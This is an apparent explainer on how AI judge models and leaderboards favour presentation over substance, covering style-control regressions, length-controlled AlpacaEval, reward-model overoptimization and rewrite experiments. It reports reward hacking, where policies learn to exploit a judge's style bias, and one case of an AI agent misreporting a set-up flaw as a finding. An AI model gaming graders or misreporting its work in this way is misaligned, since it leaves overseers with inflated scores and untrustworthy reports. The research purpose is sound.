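# Separating presentation from substance when AI models grade other models

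## How model judges work and why a preference for style can be exploited

A judge model is a large language model that grades other models' answers. To find out which of two chatbots gives better answers, someone can have a judge model compare them, which costs far less than paying people to do it. Developers use these verdicts to rank models on leaderboards, choose training data and provide the reward for training new models. The practice is usually called LLM-as-a-judge.

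A model judge's verdict can depend on how an answer looks as well as on what it contains. Judges have tended to favour length, neat formatting and a confident tone, which often accompany good work but don't guarantee it. On a leaderboard, this preference puts some models in the wrong order. It does more damage in training, because the model being trained learns to produce the style the judge favours. Many researchers are now trying to build graders that respond only to content, and much of the difficulty is in telling whether a grader is harder to exploit or only looks less biased on a fixed test.

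The problem has grown as models take on work that has no answer key. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on work tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. Such work can look finished while falling short, so a grader swayed by polish may pass it. Models also tend to rate their own writing more highly than other models' writing. This self-preference overlaps with a preference for style, because a model's answers carry its habits of wording and layout, but the two are not quite the same. Better models may not fix this. *When AI Grades AI* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues compared 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could make it worse.

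### Grading one answer or choosing between two

In pointwise grading, the judge reads a single answer and scores it, say 7 out of 10, often with a list of criteria or a reference answer. In pairwise grading, it reads two answers to the same request and picks one. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) also lists a listwise form, for judging several answers together. Pairwise verdicts are central to collecting preferences for training, as *RealMath-Eval* (2026) explains. Uses that need an absolute score, such as giving partial credit for a student's solution, call for pointwise grading.

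Scoring answers one at a time and choosing between them can give different results. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports an experiment with 29 tasks and two small OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, which repeated every judgment 50 times with each method. When the judges scored answers separately, the average gap between competitors was only 0.19 to 0.36 points out of 10, too small to be statistically significant overall. Yet the same judges often named a winner when they had to choose, and on average 13.6% of those choices flipped between identical runs. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning altered the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tried. Both judges are old and 29 tasks is not many, so the percentages probably do not carry over to a frontier model of late 2026, but the mechanism should. When a judge has to choose between two nearly equal answers and substance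 does not settle the choice, the order of the answers, chance or presentation will.

A reward model is a network that learns from many such choices to give any answer a number. The usual training method assumes that

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))),

where r is the number the network assigns. Training adjusts the network until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. Nothing in the fit concerns the reason for a choice. If the longer answer won 60% of the recorded comparisons, giving some credit for length will tend to improve the fit, whether the labellers liked length or the longer answers simply happened to be better. The credit for length then stays in the reward model, and applies just as much to an answer that is long for no reason.

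### What selection and training do with a score

The simplest use of a score is best-of-n selection, in which a model generates n answers to a request and the system keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the model. Reinforcement learning uses scores to train the model. The model being trained, called the policy, produces answers, and a judge or reward model scores them. The training algorithm then makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This cycle repeats, often for hundreds or thousands of steps.

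*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compares best-of-n with reinforcement learning. It describes best-of-n as a search close to the original policy, whereas each step of reinforcement learning starts from where the last one ended. Best-of-n can therefore reward only the flattery or padding that a policy already produces occasionally, while reinforcement learning can make it constant and then build on it.

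Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising models on work that the supervisor cannot fully check alone, such as a very long program or a technical argument outside the supervisor's field. Model judges are one of its main tools, but style is most likely to influence them on this kind of work, because a grader that cannot follow an argument can still respond to its fluency and organisation.

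### Presentation and substance

Suppose the question is which is larger, 3/8 or 2/5. A plain answer:

> 2/5. In fortieths, 3/8 is 15 and 2/5 is 16.

A polished answer:

> Great question! Let's compare these fractions step by step.
>
> - **3/8** = 15/40
> - **2/5** = 16/40
>
> Since 16 is greater than 15, **2/5 is the larger fraction.**

Both versions make the same claim and support it with the same arithmetic, but they differ in presentation. Presentation means the features of an answer that can change while its claims and reasoning stay the same, such as length, formatting, tone and wording. Substance means the claims, reasoning and evidence, and whether they are correct and meet the request. Swapping the 15 and the 16 in the polished version, so that it concludes in favour of 3/8, would make the answer wrong without changing its presentation.

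A judge shows style invariance if it gives the two correct versions the same score, and substance sensitivity if it scores the corrupted version lower. A judge can have either property without the other.

Presentation and substance are not always this easy to separate. For a ten-year-old learning fractions, the spaced-out version may be the better answer, because the request was in effect for an explanation the child can follow. In design work, clarity can be most of the task. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) asked Claude Fable 5.1 for a graphic in Epoch's style. The model crammed so much information into the chart that it failed to communicate, while Epoch's own designer made a clean, simple one. A judge that ignored layout would miss the main fault in the model's chart.

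Framing can alter the claim itself. In the same project, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with too small a token budget (the limit on how much text each tested model could produce), so 22% of runs returned no answer. Its write-up treated these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities, when they came from a flaw in the set-up. An accurate write-up would have reported the same number but attributed it to that flaw. Changing the stated confidence also changes the claim. "This is a tension headache" and "this is probably a tension headache" differ by only one word, but they require different evidence. An editing pass that removes hedges "for style" therefore changes the substance, and a good judge's score should change too.

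A rough way to tell whether two versions of a response differ only in presentation is to imagine a reader who believes everything in both. The difference is presentation if that reader would end up with the same beliefs, held with the same confidence, and could use them equally well for the purpose of the request. People will still disagree about particular cases, which limits how precisely any experiment can claim to have held content fixed.

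### The score as a sum

A simple model makes the risk easier to reason about:

score = true quality + style bias + noise.

A judge's score can be written as the sum of true quality, style bias and noise. True quality is what the grading is meant to measure. Style bias is how much an answer's presentation raises or lowers the score. Noise is how much the score varies when the same judge grades the same answer again. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) use the same sum and define reward hacking as a rise in the bias term while true quality stalls or falls.

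Noise and bias both hurt selection, but averaging many verdicts on the same answer reduces only the noise. A policy can also learn to exploit the bias, because the bias is tied to features that the policy controls. Those features are often easy to produce. Adding a bulleted list, for example, requires none of the understanding that may be needed to find the right answer.

Suppose a policy produces 16 candidate answers whose true quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Style bias is also normally distributed with mean 0, independent of quality, and there is no noise. An unbiased judge picks the best of the 16, which has an average quality of 1.77, the expected maximum of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution.

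With style bias of standard deviation s, the scores have variance 1 + s², and the top score averages 1.77 × √(1 + s²). Only part of that comes from quality. By the formula that Gao and colleagues give for a proxy made of true reward plus independent noise, the share is quality's share of the variance, 1 / (1 + s²). Multiplying the two gives the expected quality of the chosen answer:

1.77 / √(1 + s²).

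The winner's average quality is 1.58 when s = 0.5, a modest loss, and 0.98 when s = 1.5. An unbiased judge choosing from only four candidates would do slightly better, at 1.03. Yet the biased judge's winner at s = 1.5 has an average score of 3.18, of which 2.20 is style, so anyone who looks only at scores will think selection is going very well.

Suppose the developer then finds that length and formatting account for three quarters of the variance of the larger bias, and subtracts their effect from every score. The variance of the bias falls from 2.25 to 0.56, its standard deviation falls from 1.5 to 0.75, and expected quality rises to 1.41, which recovers most of the loss. But the remaining quarter comes from features that nobody measured, perhaps a warm tone or a confident one, and the developer now trains the policy on the corrected score. If training widens the variation in those features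 until the total bias is as large as it was before the correction, quality falls back to 0.98.

| Situation | Standard deviation of style bias | Average score of the chosen answer | Average quality of the chosen answer | Chance of picking the better of two random answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased judge | 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 100% |
| Small bias | 0.5 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 85% |
| Large bias | 1.5 | 3.18 | 0.98 | 69% |
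| Large bias, measured part removed | 0.75 | 2.21 | 1.41 | 80% |
| Same correction, after training widens the unmeasured part | 1.5 | 3.18 | 0.98 | 69% |

The last column matters because judges and reward models are usually tested by their accuracy on pairs. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) uses the same normality assumptions to derive a relation between accuracy on a test set and the quality lost in selection. In the example, the correction raises accuracy from 69% to 80%. A developer who keeps testing on the original answers will still measure 80% after training, because those answers have not changed, but accuracy on the policy's new answers will have fallen back to 69%.

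The widening is an assumption, chosen to show what can happen. Training might instead push every answer toward the same warm tone, which would inflate all the scores but do less harm to the choice among candidates. Bias and quality are also rarely independent in practice. A judge may give bullet points little weight when it can check the arithmetic and much more when it cannot.

In one respect the model is too optimistic. With normal variables, more selection always means more true quality, only less than the score suggests. Gao and colleagues saw something worse. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they let a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judgment, trained smaller reward models on its choices, and then optimised answers against the small ones while tracking the large one. The large model's score rose at first and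 later fell. For best-of-n they fitted the curve

true reward = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence (a standard measure of how far the selected answers have moved from the original policy's) and α and β depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and drops below its starting point beyond α/β. They fitted it on data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it, successfully, up to n = 60,000. As they note, a peak is impossible if the only problem is independent, well-behaved noise, so some other failure must have been at work. These were GPT-3 models and the "truth" was itself a model, but *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also describes a rise and then a fall as common when training optimises a proxy reward, and warns that stopping early to avoid the fall can give up true reward too.

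Current judges showed little length bias in one recent test. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges, including frontier models from early 2026, on MT-Bench, a set of answer pairs with human preferences. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, so the length effects reported in 2023 may no longer apply. However, the figure covers only length, under one grading prompt, and does not hold quality fixed. The answers were also a fixed set, not written by a policy that had learned to please that particular judge, so in terms of the example, the figure describes part of the bias before training starts.

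### What would count as evidence

The easiest way to test a judge for style bias is to rewrite the answers in another style and check whether its scores stay stable. This measures only style invariance, so a judge that gives every answer 5 out of 10 passes perfectly. In the 16-candidate example, that judge produces a 16-way tie, so the choice is random and the expected quality is 0, the average of the pool. The judge with the large style bias fails the test badly but still achieves an expected quality of 0.98, so the judge that does better on this test can be worse at choosing answers. The same problem can arise in training, because an objective that rewards only stable scores can push a reward model toward giving every answer the same score.

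A similar mistake is to trust a judge because it gives the same verdict when asked again. Norman and colleagues point out that a judge that always picked answer A would have perfect test–retest reliability. They found two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that had a test–retest reliability of at least 0.95 but favored answers in a particular position, departing from an even split by 19 and 12.5 percentage points.

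Conflict tests are more demanding because the better answer has the plainer or worse presentation, and the judge has to choose it anyway. One example is the pairing of the two-line correct answer about fractions with the polished wrong one. The constant judge cannot pass, since it has no basis for choosing. In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) built a similar test by having a strong model restyle the worse answer in each pair while preserving its outcome as far as possible. Across seven open models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, error rates rose by 6.9 percentage points on average, and by 11.1 in mathematics, where the judges had previously made the fewest mistakes. Some increase was bound to appear, because Lai and colleagues kept only the biases that raised errors on that same benchmark, so the size of the increase is more informative than the fact that it occurred.

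A judge that always prefers the plainer answer can get every item in a conflict test right without reading for content, so a sound test also needs pairs in which the better answer is the more polished one. A conflict test also covers only the styles its builder chose to include. A judge can be unaffected by bold type and bullet points in every item and still favor a style the test left out. In the example, such styles correspond to the unmeasured quarter of the variance.

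The strongest evidence comes from studies in which researchers let the judge choose among many candidates, or train a policy on its scores, and then check the quality of the output with a method that had no part in the selection or training. That method can be an answer key, software tests, human experts, or stronger models that serve only as reference judges. Only this kind of study gives a policy the chance to learn to exploit biases that the developer missed.

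The choice of evaluator still needs care, because both reference judges and people may share the preferences of the judge that supplied the reward. Norman and colleagues ranked Llama 3.3 70B fifth of 21 judges by agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench, but 20th on JudgeBench, whose labels record objective correctness. Raw agreement percentages can also mislead. On MT-Bench, 85% agreement with the human labels corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.48, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

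The amount of optimisation also matters. A judge that works well when it picks from 16 candidates may fail when it picks from 10,000, or after a long run of reinforcement learning, as the rise and fall in Gao and colleagues' experiments suggests. A result of this kind is therefore evidence that a judge is reliable only up to about the amount of optimisation the researchers applied.

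## Statistical style control on recorded votes and verdicts

The easiest way to correct for a preference for style is to adjust the verdicts afterwards, without changing the judge. Style control does this with a regression on recorded comparisons. It estimates how the judges would have chosen if certain style features, such as length, had been equal in the two answers. The best-known version uses people's votes from Chatbot Arena (now called Arena), a website where a visitor types a request, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor picks the better answer. The same method also works on verdicts from a judge model.

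### From votes to ratings

The Bradley–Terry model turns these votes into a ranking. It gives every chatbot one number, its strength β, and assumes that

log-odds that A beats B = β_A − β_B.

The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). Reward models use the same curve, but here each strength belongs to a chatbot instead of a single answer. Ordinary logistic regression finds the strengths that make the recorded outcomes most probable. Each vote is a row with one column per chatbot, holding 1 for the chatbot on the left, −1 for the one on the right and 0 for the others. The outcome is 1 if the left-hand answer won.

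The predictions depend only on differences between models' strengths, so a leaderboard has to choose a reference point for its scores. LMArena (2025) fixed an old Mixtral model's score at 1,114 points. On the usual scale, every 400 points of lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning.

In August 2024 LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, added columns for style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) gives the new regression, which in this notation is

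log-odds that A beats B = β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄.

The four z terms compare the answers' length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and their numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. Each is a difference divided by a sum:

z = (feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B).

LMSYS then standardised these values so that the γ coefficients are comparable. Dividing by the sum makes the gap relative, so a 20-token difference gives a z of 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40.

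Suppose A's answer has 600 tokens and B's has 200. The length feature is 400 / 800 = 0.5. With an illustrative coefficient of 0.5, and leaving out the standardisation, length adds 0.25 to A's log-odds. If A wins 60% of such votes, its log-odds are 0.405. Subtracting the length term leaves 0.155, or a win rate of about 54% at equal length. On the leaderboard's scale, A's lead shrinks from 70 points to 27.

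The regression can estimate γ only because each chatbot's responses vary from vote to vote. If each chatbot always wrote the same amount, the regression could hardly separate the effect of length from the chatbot's strength. The length coefficient therefore depends mostly on whether chatbots win more often when they write more than usual.

### Which models rose and fell

Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. A difference of one standard deviation in length turns an even contest into roughly 56 to 44, while the same difference in lists gives less than 51 to 49.

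When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111 and the one for bold text to 0.056. Longer answers tend to have more formatting, so the formatting coefficients included some of the effect of length. Any other style feature left out of the regression can similarly distort the coefficients of features that tend to appear with it, or the estimated strengths of the chatbots that use it most.

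Which features go into the regression also affects the ranking, as a selection of LMSYS's results shows. Several models can share a rank.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024) | 10 | 8 | 13 | 10 |
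| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, had tied for sixth place with much larger models but fell well below them under style control. The Claude models rose, which fitted the experience of users who had wondered why Claude ranked so low. Llama 3.1 405B stayed sixth overall and rose only from fourth to third on hard prompts, although LMSYS describes it as rising substantially. Gemini 1.5 Pro moved up under one partial control, down under the other, and returned to its original rank under the full control, so a style-controlled rank depends on which features are controlled.

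The following year Arena added emoji count and tone to the list. Gemini 2.0 Flash labeled the tone of each chatbot's side of a conversation on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. With these features in the regression, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7 rose. Positive tone still had a strong effect when Arena removed the formatting features. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78%.

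Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time. Arena says this is probably because some users ask for harshness, with requests such as "Roast me", and vote for the chatbot that complies. Tone is part of the substance for those requests, but the regression doesn't distinguish them from others, so correcting for tone as style also removes credit for doing what the user asked.

### What Arena shows today

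Style control began as an optional view and is now the default. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) dates the change to May 2025 and describes a control that uses the original four features, without terms for emoji or tone. Arena also publishes uncorrected versions of its text, vision, search and document rankings, so anyone can compare the two.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records an exception for search, where the company made the ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking the default in August 2025 because style affected votes on search answers differently. The same changelog shows that the method behind style control extends easily to other biases. In 2026 Arena began turning some one-to-one chats into comparisons partway through, and the new votes favoured both the left-hand answer and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier turns. In May Arena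 added a column for each bias so that the fit could account for it. This works for any bias that someone has noticed and can measure.

Voters' tastes seem fairly steady on Arena itself, where LMArena found little change in the style coefficients over time, but they may not carry over to other sites. In RSI Arena, ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same base model, and people then compared the results in two rounds of voting. The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes in the first round. Huang and colleagues fitted the four coefficients afresh in each round, with these results:

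| Feature | Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

The first-round fit used only 795 votes and the second 1,096, so most of these estimates are rough. The 95% interval for length in the first round runs from −0.036 to 0.370, which includes both no effect and Arena's figure. The evidence on lists is stronger, since the coefficient's interval is entirely above Arena's 0.031 in both rounds. Huang and colleagues counted individual list items, though, so their feature may not exactly match Arena's 2024 one. A leaderboard that used Arena's 2024 coefficients instead of fitting its own would probably have under-corrected for lists.

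Without style control, the reference model, NVIDIA's own chatbot built from the same base, led the best agent-trained model by 1,182 points to 1,161. Correcting for style left the two nearly level, at 1,095 and 1,094.

### Loading time and the risk of over-correcting

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) applies the same idea to votes people cast during ordinary conversations in Scale's chat application. Its regression controls for differences in token count, number of Markdown elements (the markup behind headers, bold text and lists) and loading time. In the raw votes, an answer 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival won 20% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens longer won 67% of the time. With all three controls, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first place to fourth, GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first, and Claude Opus 4.1 stayed second.

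Surprisingly, users preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale suggests that they took the wait as a sign of more thorough thinking, but acknowledges that an unmeasured factor might explain the pattern. Controlling for loading time alone dropped Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second to seventh place.

That drop may be partly undeserved. A model with extended thinking is slow because it reasons before it answers, and in Scale's data the thinking versions of Claude did better than the ordinary versions on difficult prompts. If reasoning causes both the delay and the better answer, controlling for the delay removes some of the credit for the reasoning. Length can work the same way, since an answer may be long because it includes a careful explanation. Adding a feature to a regression is therefore not always safer than leaving it out. Leaving it out can bias the ratings, but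 if good work tends to produce the feature, controlling for it can remove some of the quality that the ratings are supposed to measure.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval replaces the voters with a judge model. The evaluated model and a fixed baseline both answer 805 requests, and a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo compares each pair and gives the probability that it prefers the evaluated model's answer. The average of these probabilities is the win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. For model m, baseline b and request x, they fitted

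log-odds that m beats b = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ · tanh(L / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) · d_x.

The θ terms are overall strengths, as in Bradley–Terry. L is the length of m's answer minus the length of b's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. Because tanh levels off towards 1 or −1, once one answer is much longer than the other, making it even longer has little further effect. In the last term, d_x measures how hard the request is for the baseline, and the ψs set how much that difficulty matters for each model.

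Dubois and colleagues compute the corrected score by setting the length term to zero, converting the remaining log-odds into a probability for each request, and averaging these probabilities. A model compared with itself still scores 50%, and swapping model and baseline still turns a 40% win rate into 60%. Dividing the score by length would not usually preserve these properties.

Arena estimates one length coefficient for all models, whereas here each model has its own φ. New models can therefore join the leaderboard without changing old scores, but a separate φ also creates a weakness that model builders could exploit. If a model's bad answers all happen to be short, the fit can attribute their poor results to length and predict that the model would have done well at full length. Dubois and colleagues tested an extreme case with artificially shortened answers, and the correction raised their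 win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. A mild penalty on large values of φ reduced that to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

The main test was whether a model could raise its score just by writing more. Dubois and colleagues asked each model for answers that were as concise as possible while still giving all the necessary information, and separately for as much detail as possible. The table gives some of the win rates, in percent, with the ordinary rate before each arrow and the length-controlled rate after it:

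| Model | Concise prompt | Normal prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |

Asking Claude 2.1 for detail raised its ordinary score well above GPT-4's, but its corrected score only matched GPT-4's. Across the models, the correction reduced the normalised standard deviation between the three prompts from 25% to 10%.

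The ideal figure may not be zero, because the prompts did not hold content fixed and a model that tries to be brief may drop something useful. GPT-4 Turbo's fall from 50.0% to 41.9% under the concise prompt could be leftover length bias, or the fuller answers could have been better. The test does show that asking for more words now raises the score much less, which makes the score harder to exploit in that one way.

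The changes on the leaderboard suggest that some developers had been benefiting, intentionally or not, from AlpacaEval's bias toward long answers. GPT-4 from June 2023, which wrote short answers, gained 20 places. Open models that had gone through preference training were among those that fell the most. One Mistral model, which used best-of-16 selection and wrote answers more than twice as long as GPT-4's, fell eight places. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with open models having exploited the bias.

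### Whether agreement with Arena is good evidence

Dubois and colleagues also compared the corrected ranking with Chatbot Arena's. Over 38 models, the Spearman correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree in order, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The increase is suggestive but not conclusive (bootstrap p = 0.07). A larger problem is that Arena's voters also have style preferences, and in early 2024 the site did not yet correct for them. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge this, calling Arena a silver standard and noting that internet users may respond more to surface features than to accuracy.

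A simple example shows how much this matters. Suppose quality and length vary independently across models, and by the same amount. Voters score a model by its quality plus 0.3 times its length, and an uncorrected judge scores it by quality plus 1.0 times length. The ordinary (Pearson) correlations with the voters' scores and with true quality would then be:

| Weight the judge gives to length | Correlation with voters | Correlation with quality |
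|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 0 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Removing all of the length bias improves agreement with the voters, as it did for AlpacaEval. But the judge that shares the voters' bias agrees with them perfectly, and the unbiased judge comes second. A developer who tuned a judge for the highest correlation with Arena would therefore stop at 0.3. The rise from 0.94 to 0.98 is good evidence that the original judge gave length more weight than people did and that the correction brought its ranking closer to theirs. It is much weaker evidence that the ranking now follows substance.

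High correlations are also easy to get when models differ widely in ability. The uncorrected score already reached 0.94, even though changing the prompt could almost triple GPT-4 Turbo's win rate. A correlation across models that were not prompted to be wordy is weak evidence of how the score responds to such prompts.

Human preference and correctness can also diverge among current models. In RSI Arena, the ranking from WildBench, a chat benchmark with a model judge, correlated at 0.95 with people's ratings. But the chatbot that scored best on the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition with an answer key, ranked eighth of ten in the human vote. Neither result is wrong, since most users do not ask competition questions, but agreement with voters would be poor evidence that a judge can check mathematics.

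### What recorded votes cannot settle

In the example with answers of 600 and 200 tokens, style control cut the longer answer's win rate from 60% to 54%. This correction was right if the extra 400 tokens only repeated the point and voters liked the look of a full page. But if the model used those tokens to check its working and caught mistakes, and voters rewarded the answer for being correct, the correction removed 43 points of a 70-point rating lead that the model had earned. The votes and token counts could be identical in both cases, so the regression would give the same coefficient.

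This is confounding, because length and quality go together and which of them voters responded to can't be determined from recorded votes. LMSYS gives the similar example of a chain-of-thought explanation, which sets out the reasoning step by step and may make an answer both longer and better. More votes would make the estimate of the mixed effect more precise but would not separate length from quality.

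The length coefficient can also come out too small. Some chatbots ramble on questions they can't answer well, so their longer answers are often their worse ones. If voters dislike the mistakes but like the length, the two effects partly cancel. Style control would then leave much of the length bias in place while making it look as if there was little to remove. To separate the two effects, researchers have to change the style themselves, by randomising it or by rewriting the same answer in two styles. LMSYS planned randomised trials for this reason.

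A single coefficient also averages over every kind of request. Voters may strongly favor longer answers in travel advice but barely favor them in arithmetic, so the coefficient would correct too little for travel advice and too much for arithmetic. Arena treats search separately, which suggests that these differences are large enough to matter.

Even a perfect estimate would cover only the features in the regression. Arena's work on tone, for example, showed that the original list had left out something voters cared about. *Turning Bias into Bugs* (Yang, Hooi and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, found that changing an answer's style without changing its meaning raised model judges' scores despite standard style control.

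Correcting a leaderboard also does not change the reward used in training. The correction applies to a model's overall rating after the votes have been collected, so a reward model trained on the original votes or verdicts still rewards length.

The second stage of RSI Arena came close to this situation. Each agent received the votes on its own chatbot and had three more days to improve it. The median answer from the chatbot trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash grew from 61 tokens to 508. This chatbot also made the largest gain in style-controlled rating, moving from 207 points behind NVIDIA's chatbot to 35 behind. Its original answers were probably too short for many requests, so much of the gain may be real. But the style correction may also have been too small for such a large change in length. Benchmark scores don't strongly support either explanation, because changes in benchmark results across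 the ten chatbots were unrelated to changes in human ratings (correlation −0.19).

Developers can apply the correction during training. Dubois and colleagues suggest applying their regression to the reward, and other researchers build a length correction into the reward model. The coefficient would still come from answers written before training began. Dubois and colleagues point out that a feature that predicts preference at first can stop doing so once model builders optimise for the score. A developer who relied on the correction would need to collect verdicts on the policy's new answers and refit the coefficient as training went on.

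## Experiments that change the style and keep the content

Recorded votes mix the effects of style and content. An experiment can separate them by changing only the style of an answer. A rewriting model produces a second version, for example by shortening the answer or turning its bullet points into prose. A person or a program checks that the new version makes the same claims with the same confidence. The judge then scores both versions, and a consistent difference between the scores is an effect of style. Because each comparison is between two versions of the same answer, any tendency of stronger chatbots to write longer answers doesn't distort the result.

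Most studies check only roughly that the meaning has stayed the same. For some of its changes, *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) required a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between the old and new texts. Cosine similarity measures how closely a model's numerical summaries of the two texts point in the same direction, which mostly reflects topic and general sense. In the earlier example about 3/8 and 2/5, swapping the 15 and the 16 would reverse the conclusion but probably barely change the similarity.

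*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026), a study outside model grading, audited its rewrites more carefully. Models rewrote US consumers' complaints about financial companies in styles typical of different ages, places, levels of education and social status, with an instruction to keep every fact. Two other models then compared the rewrites of 40 complaints with the originals and flagged changes that could affect the outcome. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 3.3% of the rewrites and GPT-5.2 flagged 11.7%. Both caught at least 98% of the changes planted as a test. On the ordinary rewrites they gave the same verdict 84.5% of the time, but because both left most rewrites unflagged, that is only slightly better than chance (Cohen's kappa 0.16). Some rewrites in a study like this probably change the substance, though nobody knows exactly how many, and those rewrites alone could produce a style effect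 of a few percentage points.

### Why the rewriting model is a confounder

Even a faithful rewrite changes more than the feature under study. A model asked to shorten an answer may also fix its spelling and grammar and flatten its tone, and the judge may respond to any of these. The difference between the original's and the rewrite's scores then reflects both the change in length and the rewriter's other changes.

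The model that rewrites a text can have a large effect on its score. In Priest's data, two models each rewrote every complaint in the same 36 styles, and Jev, a model that gives a probability for each possible remedy, scored the results. Among versions of the same complaint, systematic differences between the two rewriters accounted for 47% of the variance in the probability Jev gave to a payment, while effects of the intended style that held for both rewriters accounted for 1.6%.

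*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) corrects for the rewriter's side effects by rewriting twice. One rewrite removes the feature, another puts it back, and the method compares these two rewrites instead of using the original. Both have the rewriter's spelling and tone, so most of the side effects cancel.

Suppose a reward model gives a long answer 7.0. The rewriter shortens it, and the short version scores 6.2. The rewriter then expands the short version to the original length, and the result scores 6.5.

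| Comparison | Calculation | Estimated effect of length |
|---|---|---|
| Original with its shortened version | 7.0 − 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Re-lengthened version with the shortened version | 6.5 − 6.2 | 0.3 |

The other 0.5 is the gap between the two long versions, so length cannot explain it. Perhaps the original had a vivid example that the rewriter made bland on the first pass and did not restore on the second. Scores are noisy, so RATE averages over a whole dataset rather than relying on a single answer. If an answer starts out short, the rewriter lengthens it and then shortens it. Reber and colleagues also provide a separate estimate for each direction, since cutting a long answer and expanding a short one may change the score by different amounts.

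The method assumes that a score splits into two parts:

score = (part from length and from what the rewriter leaves alone) + (part from the rewriter's side effects).

It also assumes that the side effects follow the same distribution whether the rewriter is shortening or lengthening. Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased under these two assumptions. The second may not hold for length, because a model may add a supporting fact when it lengthens an answer or drop one when it shortens an answer. The two rewrites would then differ in substance, and the 0.3 would include the value of that fact.

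To test RATE on a case where they knew the right answer, Reber and colleagues added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. Typos should lower a reward model's score, but the first letter should not affect it. One review with typos in 30% of its words scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant and also fixed the spelling without being asked, which raised the score to −5.6. A second rewrite made it begin with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while RATE compares the two rewrites and correctly finds no effect. Over the whole dataset, the simpler estimates moved further from zero as the number of typos grew, while RATE's stayed close to zero.

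The naive method, which compares long answers with different, shorter ones, gave much larger length effects than RATE did on several leading reward models. Reber and colleagues suggest that much of the reported length bias may come from the evaluation data. The naive method can also mislead developers about their fixes. NCSOFT built a reward model to correct several biases in an earlier one, including length bias. RATE showed a smaller improvement on length than the naive method did, and signs that the new model might be penalising complexity.

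A RATE estimate measures how strongly a feature affects a score. It does not show whether that effect is a mistake. Reber and colleagues acknowledge that it also does not show how a policy trained on that score would behave.

### Rewording both answers in a pair

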